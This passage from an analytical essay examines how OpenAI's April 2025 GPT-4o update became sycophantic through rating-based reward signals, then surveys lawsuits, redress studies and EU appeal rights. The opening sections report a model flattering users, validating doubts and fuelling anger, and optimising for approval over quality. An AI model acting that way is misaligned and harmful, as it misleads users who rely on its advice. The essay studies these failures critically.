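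AI researchers call this fault sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers to make those answers look better without being better. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a mild example. A user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI admitted that the model also did worse, validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

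### From a thumbs-up to a reward

The fullest description of the training is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published a week after the update. OpenAI's engineers go through these steps:

1. They take a base model, which has learned to predict text from an enormous amount of it.
2. They train it further on good answers that people or existing models have written.
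3. They give it a prompt and have it write responses.
4. They score each response with several reward signals. These cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.
5. They adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring responses and less likely to write low-scoring ones.

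The last three steps are called reinforcement learning, and they repeat many times. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI did not explain how it turned the ratings into scores. Developers commonly train a second model to predict whether a user would approve of a response, because no user has seen the responses the chatbot writes during training. One user's rating of one response then influences how the chatbot responds to everyone.

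Using ratings was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second explanation, it said the update had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

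### When flattery wins

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether to put her savings of £20,000 into a café. A candid answer warns her that the rent would use up most of the takings. A flattering answer praises her courage and suggests a name. The training scores each answer with this formula:

reward = quality + w × approval rate

The weight w sets how much users' approval counts. The candid answer has a quality of 0.80 and an approval rate of 0.60, while the flattering answer has a quality of 0.70 and an approval rate of 0.85. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real formula.

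| Weight w | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.87 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 1.04 | 1.04 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.21 | Flattering |

The candid answer leads by 0.10 on quality and trails by 0.25 on approval, so the two answers tie when w is 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4. Training makes the candid answer more likely when w is below 0.4 and the flattering one more likely when w is above it. This shift towards flattery can happen without anyone at the company wanting it. An engineer who raises w from 0.3 to 0.5 could sincerely describe the change as paying more attention to users.

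The flattering answer can also score higher if w stays the same. If another change to the training halves the influence of quality, the candid answer leads by only 0.05, and the tipping point for w drops to 0.2. A weight of 0.3, which previously favoured the candid answer, now favours the flattering one. This is roughly what OpenAI meant when it said that several harmless-looking changes had combined.

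Eight months later the café closes and the woman has lost her savings. She is unlikely to go back and change her rating, so the company's only record of her opinion is still a thumbs-up.

### The tests before launch

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Results were generally good in offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions without involving users. None of the tests that could delay a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

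OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new model. But the test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured what the new reward signal had trained the model to produce. In the café example, the flattering answer would get 850 thumbs-ups from 1,000 people, against 600 for the candid one, so the flattering model would pass easily.

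Staff with long experience of designing the model's behaviour also spent time talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that these staff had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some had worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if nobody recorded the discussion as a formal objection, though they give different impressions of how much the company knew.

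A few OpenAI staff were uneasy about the update, but the company launched it because test users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The decision is more understandable than its outcome suggests, since a company that stopped every update because a tester disliked its tone would release very little. The lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse because, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

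### Withdrawal and promises

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained in public about the flattery. Late on Sunday, to reduce the damage quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI replaced the withdrawn model, which staff called HH, with an earlier version from late March, called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back any further because that would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

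OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to what expert testers noticed, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it directly. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. (It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.)

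These are sensible changes, and OpenAI was frank about its mistakes. But in Bovens's terms, the company was volunteering information. Nobody outside it could question the testers or penalise OpenAI for breaking its promises. OpenAI offered nothing in either account to people who had already acted on the model's advice.

### Counting return visits

The ratings favoured HH, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to it daily. The journalists, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, traced this measure to early 2023, when OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who had cared more about whether a research demonstration was impressive. By April 2025, how often users returned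 had become an important measure of success.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended it by saying that people return to a product they find useful. They often do, and someone who comes back every week for help with spreadsheets is probably getting it. But a return visit is recorded the same way if the person has come to depend on the chatbot. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, not because ChatGPT harmed them, but either way frequent use is poor evidence of a user's well-being.

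Pressure from competitors made the measure more important. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly".

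ChatGPT's users could leave, and OpenAI listened to them, as the explanation based on dependence predicts. Unfortunately, some of them were asking for the warmth that had helped draw other people into delusions.

### Emails to the chief executive

In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a rush of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this had put the behaviour "on our radar". OpenAI still launched HH the following month without testing it for sycophancy.

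The emails were easy to misread because many of the senders were delighted and might have given the same conversations a thumbs-up. OpenAI also had no routine way to count similar conversations. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The people in their article include a mother in Maine who believed she could talk to spirits, an accountant in New York who believed he lived in a simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto who believed he had found a formula that would break the internet. None of them lived in a poor country. This supports Goldberg's doubt about whether the problems in the 2021 study were particularly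 Indian.

OpenAI could have foreseen some of this. In 2020 its staff argued over Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends that used OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Other employees replied that adults should be free to do as they wished. Krueger said the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

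### What later tests found

Some independent evidence of improvement had appeared by October 2025. Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It gave advice for the particular condition instead of only recommending a crisis line. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said it still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though weaker when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

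These tests cover only part of sycophancy, because a model can respond well to someone in crisis and still praise a bad business plan. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5 since then, so the results do not show how much its current models flatter people.

GPT-4o remained available for many months after the April update. OpenAI told developers that their access to one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, would end on 16 February 2026, according to a report on Ground News' page for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The deadline did not apply to people using GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

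### Are ratings a form of listening?

A defender of ratings could argue that they let OpenAI hear from more people than any complaints department could. Users can rate an answer in a second, in any language and without a lawyer. Ratings also reach people who would never write a complaint, perhaps including the Indian borrowers who blamed themselves for what loan apps did to them. And unlike an unread email, a rating can change the product.

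This is a good case for collecting ratings, and the April update is no reason to stop. The update also suggests that a company can reduce people to their traces without despising them, since OpenAI wanted to use the ratings to give people answers they liked. But a rating can convey very little of what a harmed person needs to tell a company. It records approval at the moment of use, so it doesn't reflect the failure of the café eight months later. It also doesn't include a reason, so the shopkeeper's thumbs-down might mean that the tax date was wrong or that the answer was too long. A user can't request compensation through a rating, and OpenAI doesn't have to reply to one.

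Averages also hide rare harm. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, though some people would show such signs whether or not they used a chatbot. At that rate, an A/B test on 100,000 people would include about 70 of them. If all 70 switched from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. If the chatbot had captivated them, their ratings would make the new version look better.

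OpenAI planned to correct this by giving long-term satisfaction much more weight. Asking the woman a year later whether the advice had worked would probably reveal that the café had failed. A later survey would be less useful for people who had grown attached to the chatbot, because they might stay satisfied for as long as the attachment lasted, and it would miss anyone who had died.

The public complaints of April 2025 worked better than the ratings because people explained what was wrong. But the complaints came from users who recognised the flattery and disliked it, so they did not include users who believed it and had no reason to complain yet.

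### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the other lawsuits

Courts can consider what ratings leave out, and families have sued OpenAI over several deaths. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit in August 2025, according to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026). Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide on 11 April. They allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. He died two weeks before the HH update, so the update cannot have contributed.

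The translation app's log could not show the tenant's loss, but the Raines allege that OpenAI had detailed records of what Adam was discussing and never stopped the conversations. They say it could have done so with the kind of technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If the family is right, OpenAI needed someone responsible for acting on the records it had, not more knowledge of its users.

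Another plaintiff, Paul Hebert, says he tried to tell OpenAI, and alleges that it failed to respond to four suicide notifications in 2025, Tech Observer reports. According to Fortune (2025), seven more suits, filed in November 2025 over six adults and a teenager, accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

In February 2026 a California court assigned twelve cases to one judge in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them. By December there were 33 cases, including one from the family of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The cases were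 still pending then, so the families' claims remain allegations.

According to Focal News, OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the court agrees, the families could lose the use of strict liability, the rule that Nissenbaum thought worth considering. They would then have to prove negligence, which would make what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, more important.

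People who never used ChatGPT are suing too. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to put a case over a murder-suicide on hold while the state cases went ahead. According to the Daily Journal, one of his reasons was that a company may know different things about the risk to users and the risk to others. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and their families allege that public relations executives overrode the safety team's advice to report the attacker's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

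State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more in October, which could help people who cannot afford a lawyer. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Their examples of harm include poor tax advice, which was the Patna shopkeeper's problem.

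Texas has brought a similar case under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Oregon followed on 17 November. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state wants stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion in damages to compensate Oregonians. Under India's new data law, by contrast, the government would keep any fine.

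## What happened when affected people demanded redress

Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI are still undecided, but people were challenging automated decisions long before ChatGPT, and many of those disputes have ended. The institutions involved often withdrew or changed the system, but they were much less likely to pay the people it had harmed.

### Forty-three disputes

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "strike". They added cases from two earlier studies and the news, which gave them 87 candidates after removing duplicates. They included only cases in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, which ruled out critical essays and angry online discussions. They stopped at 43 disputes, when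 new ones no longer added to their categories. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed evidence.

By a count of the case table, affected people took part in 26 of the disputes, campaign groups in 31, unions and professional bodies in 14, and regulators in 12. Affected people acted without any of these allies in only two disputes. A customer won a claim against Air Canada, and a claim over voice recordings at McDonald's drive-throughs was dismissed.

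Only 15 disputes were about a system's output, such as a false match or a harmful answer, while 30 were about the institution's practices, including secrecy and poor human oversight. Many people who began by contesting one bad decision went on to ask how the system had been approved.

### Six ways to resist a complaint

Pi and colleagues sort the institutions' responses into six kinds. Many institutions used more than one.

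| Response | Disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying the algorithm | 20 | Arkansas officials defended a formula that cut home care as "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Avoiding scrutiny | 16 | Houston teachers could not at first examine the proprietary model that rated them |
| Denying responsibility | 15 | Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that employers made the hiring decisions |
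| Denying or playing down harm | 15 | Cruise, a driverless taxi company, did not at first tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restricting who can complain, or where | 9 | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | 6 | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring staff and continued the practice meanwhile |

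Courts rejected the arguments from Workday and Clearview, but the people suing still had to spend time and money answering them.

Public agencies tended to defend their algorithms, while companies more often denied responsibility. Agencies defended the algorithm in 11 of their 16 disputes and denied responsibility in two. Companies defended it in eight of their 23 disputes and denied responsibility in 11. A software company can point to its customers or suppliers, which is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, but an education ministry cannot easily claim that someone else set its pupils' grades.

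### Idaho's Medicaid budget formula

Medicaid is the American public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. In Idaho it also pays for help at home for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for a place in an institution. In 2011 the state's Department of Health and Welfare told many of them that it was cutting their budgets. The original complaint, which Courthouse News published, put the largest cuts at 42%. Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), asked how the department had calculated its figures. *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017) reports that the department told him its method was a trade secret.

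The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) from the US District Court for the District of Idaho explains how the software calculated budgets. An assessor visited each person and recorded details such as how much help they needed with eating. The software started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. One woman's budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

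The department had derived these amounts from past records, but it could use only 733 of the 3,512 it began with. One faulty record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The department estimated that the formula gave too little to 10–15% of participants. Staff had once reviewed budgets on request and raised 62% of those they reconsidered, but the department abolished this review. Officials who might have corrected a mistake lost the authority to do so, as the pension clerk in India had.

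Participants could still appeal, but few could have managed it. A manager could raise a budget only on grounds of "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and could refuse without giving reasons. Participants could not use the assessment booklet at a hearing because its publisher held the copyright. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian. When a lawyer asked one manager how the department made sure that people without family or other help could appeal, she said, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

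The trade-secret claim that Pi and colleagues stress did not last long in court. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the state offered to show the formula to the 12 residents then suing if they promised to keep it secret, and that they refused. Eppink told Stanley that the judge ordered disclosure within a couple of weeks of the filing in January 2012. The court also stopped the cuts, first for the people suing and later for everyone in the programme, which restored about $30 million of assistance a year, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process.

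The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare agreed to build a new system. Until it was ready, participants could keep the highest budget they had received since July 2011, and the department would pay trained helpers to assist with appeals, according to its *About the KW Lawsuit*. The court eventually set a deadline of June 2022, which the department missed.

One reason was that the department had chosen a new assessment whose manual was also secret. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) records that the publisher would not let participants see it "under any circumstances". The court sided with the participants, the publisher would no longer work with Idaho, and the department had to start again. The plaintiffs' lawyers had been in the group that reviewed the assessment, but apparently nobody had asked about the manual.

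In March 2025 the judge held the department in contempt. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) calls part of the contempt finding "a close call", because the department had made serious efforts. The department's main fault was postponing the new system without asking the court for more time. The judge ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring, and admitted that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising such reforms. In November 2025 the state still had no new system, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Pi and colleagues describe the settlement as incomplete in 2026, fourteen years after the lawsuit began.

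Their table lists the formula as abandoned and records no money restored. Both entries are misleading. The injunction gave participants their budgets back fairly quickly, but the old formula was still in use years later, in March 2025, and they are still waiting for the reform.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said passengers could not claim it after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. In 2023 Moffatt took the matter to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims and is designed for people without lawyers.

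Pi and colleagues cite the case as an example of blaming the AI, because Air Canada supposedly argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The phrase is not a quotation from the airline. The adjudicator used it in the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), to summarize what the airline's argument amounted to. The adjudicator rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt a little over C$800, including interest and fees. Air Canada later updated the chatbot, according to Pi and colleagues.

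The mistake was much like the wrong tax date that cost the shopkeeper in Patna Rs 5,000, but Moffatt was in a far better position to seek redress. He had a screenshot of the answer, and his loss was simply the difference between two fares. He had also bought something from the company, which did business in his province and could not easily ignore the tribunal.

His success helped other passengers less. Pi and colleagues mention no payment to anyone else who had received the same advice, and a small-claims decision does not oblige a company to look for them.

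### The A-level grades of 2020

A-levels are the exams that decide most university places in England. The government cancelled them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's algorithm largely ignored the predicted grades. It used the school's past results to work out how many of each grade the class should get, then awarded those grades in the order the teachers had ranked the pupils. If nobody at a school had recently received the top grade in physics, even an excellent physics pupil in 2020 was unlikely to get it.

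The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of grades, and state schools suffered most, according to Pi and colleagues. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust". Pupils protested and threatened legal action, and within days the government restored the teachers' grades. Senior officials resigned and Parliament held an inquiry.

Unlike the borrowers who blamed themselves when a loan app rejected them, these pupils had good reason to blame the system. They all got their results on the same morning and could compare them, and many learned that their teachers had predicted better results. They also needed an answer before university places filled up, which put pressure on the government to act quickly.

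### Why some disputes took days and others years

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that influenced the outcomes:

- whether people could show a concrete harm and trace it to someone
- whether they had allies and publicity
- what giving way would cost the institution, and whether it had an alternative
- whether anyone could enforce a decision
- how the challengers framed their demand.

They argue that strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. European regulators fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, for example, but the company has largely avoided paying because it has no offices or assets in the European Union.

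Judging by these three disputes, the speed of redress seems to depend mostly on whether an alternative is ready. The government already had the teachers' grades, so it could replace the algorithm's results almost at once. Air Canada only had to make a small payment. Idaho could also restore old budgets quickly, but no fair new formula existed, and the judge could only order the department to build one. Several other disputes ended quickly because the institution could stop using the system. Stanford's hospital, for example, gave up an algorithm that had put frontline doctors near the back of the queue for Covid vaccines, and let staff decide instead.

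Thirteen disputes ended in the year they began, but three of them achieved nothing. These three included a hunger strike outside Anthropic and an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models.

The way people framed their demands probably mattered too. The Idaho plaintiffs and the Houston teachers argued that they had no fair chance to challenge a result, and a judge can assess that claim more easily than he or she can assess a statistical model. But it is impossible to tell from 43 hand-picked disputes how much each factor contributed, because the quick successes usually had several at once. The A-level pupils, for example, had a concrete harm, enormous publicity and a ready alternative, and their parents could vote.

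### Who got paid

Institutions abandoned or withdrew the system in 16 of the 43 disputes, changed a law, policy or service in 15, and made technical repairs in five. In seven disputes, people received compensation (six) or had a loss reversed (five), and some got both. One of the seven is doubtful, because the table lists compensation from McDonald's over unpaid wages while the appendix describes the case as ongoing. Six disputes had no substantive result, and 16 were unresolved, though some had already brought partial changes.

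When a system is withdrawn, there is not always anyone to compensate. Apple cancelled its plan to scan customers' photos before the plan took effect, and Google's staff opposed a military contract that had not harmed them personally. Even so, seven out of 43 is not many for disputes that had attracted so much attention.

A much larger study, *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), found that payment was even rarer. It covered 1,060 incidents from another public collection, the AIAAIC repository. The researchers developed ten categories of "reparative action" by reading 200 incidents in which something substantial had followed, then used GPT-4 Turbo to apply them to all 1,060.

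| Goal | Action | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Statement by those responsible | 541 |
| | Public outcry | 95 |
| Attribution | Investigation | 357 |
| | Legal action | 176 |
| Remedy | Fines, charges or dismissals | 114 |
| | Compensation | 65 |
| Reform | Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 |
| | Change to the system's design | 112 |
| | Change of law or policy | 79 |
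| | Permanent discontinuation | 47 |

Some of these ten "reparative" actions do little to repair harm. A company's statement counts even if it denies everything. After one crash, Tesla published the car's records to suggest that the driver was at fault. Fines usually go to the state, so compensation is the only one of the ten actions that gives money to the people harmed, and it followed about 6% of incidents. Xiao and colleagues also found almost no sign that anyone had consulted the people harmed about what should happen next.

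The figure for compensation is approximate. When Xiao and colleagues checked 20 incidents by hand for that category, they found that the model had classified 16 correctly. They also worked mainly from press reports, so they would have missed unpublicized refunds and confidential settlements. But compensation would have to be several times as common as they found to match the number of investigations.

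### Repair before fairness

Xiao and colleagues look for repair after something has gone wrong, whereas Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang want designers to build it into the systems themselves. Their *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021) criticises the usual methods of fair machine learning, which hide attributes such as race from a model or adjust it until its results or errors are similar across groups. They think these methods treat bias as a flaw in an otherwise neutral process, although the data come from societies that have favoured some groups for generations. A model that treats everyone alike leaves in place the disadvantages this has caused. They want designers to identify who has lost out, considering how race, gender and class combine, and then build systems that favour those people. If a system cannot do this, they may prefer that it not be built.

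Suppose two patients need the same operation and have the same clinical score, but one belongs to a group that doctors have tended to refer late. An ordinary fair system would give them equal priority, while a reparative one would move the patient from that group up the list to make up for the delay.

New Zealand's health service tried something similar with a tool that took ethnicity into account when ordering surgical waiting lists. Critics called it discriminatory. An official review found it ethically justifiable, but the service dropped it in August 2024 and said clinical need should be the main consideration, according to Pi and colleagues. The critics' objection was serious, because the tool helped members of a group whether or not the health service had failed them individually, and the patients who moved down had done nothing wrong. Davis and Williams could reply that late referrals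 had already been moving people down the list, but less visibly.

That reply is fairly strong for waiting lists, where researchers can measure the delays, but weaker for someone with a specific loss. The tenant who lost €900 to a mistranslated date would gain nothing from a later model that worked better for immigrants unless the company also paid her.

### Government agencies and private products

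The Idaho plaintiffs had legal advantages that a chatbot user lacks. Due process binds governments, and American courts treat an existing Medicaid benefit as a kind of property that the state cannot take away arbitrarily. Nobody has such a right to a correct translation. Public records law also helped the plaintiffs. In its *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho declared that the state could not withhold most of the budget data under the exemptions it had claimed. The state also had to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for the first four years, under a civil rights statute meant to make such cases affordable.

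On the other hand, the participants could not switch to a different Medicaid department. A company's customers may be able to leave, and a company that fears losing them may settle complaints privately. Neither study would include those settlements. Both would also miss people who suffered a loss and told nobody, who probably far outnumber those who were quietly refunded.

### Attitudes or liability?

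Neither study recorded what institutions thought of the people who complained, so it is unknown how many of these responses came from seeing users as mere sources of data. Ordinary legal defence was common. In 31 of the 43 disputes, the institution denied responsibility, withheld information or tried to limit who could challenge it, any of which a cautious lawyer might suggest against any opponent.

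Institutions also used these tactics on regulators and elected officials, whom they had no reason to see as data. Cruise kept the worst detail of its accident from a state regulator. In Missouri, a data centre developer's confidentiality agreements prevented elected officials from telling residents about its plans. If the tactics came mainly from a low opinion of users, institutions would probably have treated regulators and politicians better.

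A few cases do show contempt or suspicion. When a user complained that a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, had given harmful advice, the charity's vice-president accused her of making it up. The Dutch tax authority's childcare benefits system treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud. But these institutions saw people as liars or cheats, which is different from seeing them as a supply of data.

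In Idaho, Eppink did not think officials knew how bad the formula was. When he questioned them under oath, each said that somebody else understood it. "Everybody was pointing around in a circle," he told Stanley. Checking the formula cost his side about $50,000, and he doubted that a state agency would choose to spend that much. But the department had planned regular tests, and a manager testified that it stopped them on legal advice once the lawsuit began. Whatever officials thought of the participants, fear of liability kept them from finding out whom the formula was hurting.

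Critics could reply that a legal defence may express the attitude they object to. When Workday argued before a judge that it only sold software to employers, it was also arguing that it owed the applicants nothing, which is the transactional framing. In such a case, the company's view of people may be inseparable from its wish to avoid paying them. A court does not have to separate the two, and Moffatt was compensated without anyone establishing what Air Canada thought of its passengers.

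## The right to appeal platform decisions in the European Union

In the European Union, someone whose account a social media company suspends can get a review without going to court, unlike Jake Moffatt, who had to take Air Canada to a tribunal, or the Idaho plaintiffs, who have needed lawyers since 2012. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives users a right to reasons, to an appeal inside the company and to a second opinion from outside it. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube operate worldwide, but only people in the EU have this set of rights. The DSA is therefore a useful test of whether users lack redress because the law is weak or because of how companies view them. So far, companies have reversed tens of millions of their own decisions on appeal, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has mostly not followed outside reviewers' recommendations.

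### A suspended account in Ghent

Suppose a baker in Ghent takes most of her orders through Instagram. One morning Instagram suspends her account for fraud, because its software has mistaken her requests for deposits for a scam. The text of the DSA, which the Council of the EU has published, gives her three steps:

1. A statement of reasons (Article 17). By the time the suspension starts, Instagram must tell her which facts and which rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how she can challenge the decision.
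2. An internal complaint (Article 20). She has at least six months to complain online, free of charge. If her complaint gives sufficient grounds, Instagram must reverse the suspension without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and software alone cannot make it.
3. An out-of-court dispute body (Article 21). She can choose any body that a national regulator has certified. It normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the dispute is highly complex.

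The outside body cannot impose a binding settlement. Instagram must engage with it in good faith but can reject its recommendation. The baker can also go to court at any stage. People who report a post have the same rights if the company decides to leave it up.

Small firms are exempt from the second and third steps unless they run a very large platform, but they still have to give reasons. The EU defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. If the baker sold her cakes through a forum with six employees, the forum would have to explain why it suspended her but would not have to hear her appeal.

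The three steps could restore her account, but they would not compensate her for the orders she lost while it was closed. Article 54 lets users seek compensation for losses from a breach of the DSA, but a company might follow the procedure perfectly and still reach the wrong decision.

### Fifty million reversals

By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through companies' internal systems, and companies had reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of all moderation decisions enforced companies' own terms rather than responding to reports of illegal content. The Digital Services Act therefore mostly makes companies justify decisions under their own rules.

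The law probably didn't cause all of these reversals. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) point out in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that many platforms already offered appeals voluntarily. The Commission also gives no comparison with users outside the EU.

Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Where platforms disclosed the outcomes, they had decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the original decisions. The rate varied enormously:

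| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

These rates are hard to interpret. SHEIN, an online clothing shop, may be unusually willing to admit mistakes, or it may make a lot of them. YouTube's low rate could mean that its moderators are accurate or that its reviewers rarely reverse decisions. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

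### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

Reversal rates also leave out everyone who never appeals. Suppose a platform makes 1,000,000 moderation decisions and 2% of them, or 20,000, are wrong. If users appeal 5% of these errors, the platform receives 1,000 justified appeals. If 80% of those appeals succeed, the platform corrects 800 errors and leaves 19,200 in place.

People whom the platform treated correctly will appeal too. If 0.2% of these 980,000 people do so and all of them lose, the platform receives 2,960 appeals in total and reverses 27% of the decisions appealed, close to the real figure of 30%. That rate would not show that the platform had corrected only 4% of its mistakes.

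A second platform might make twice as many mistakes but hide its appeal form deep in a menu, so that only 1% of the people it has wronged use it.

| | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Justified appeals | 1,000 | 400 |
| Errors corrected | 800 | 320 |
| Errors left in place | 19,200 | 39,680 |

A manager who judged quality by the number of justified complaints would prefer the second platform. People also stay silent for reasons unrelated to menus. Some open a new account, and others assume they broke a rule.

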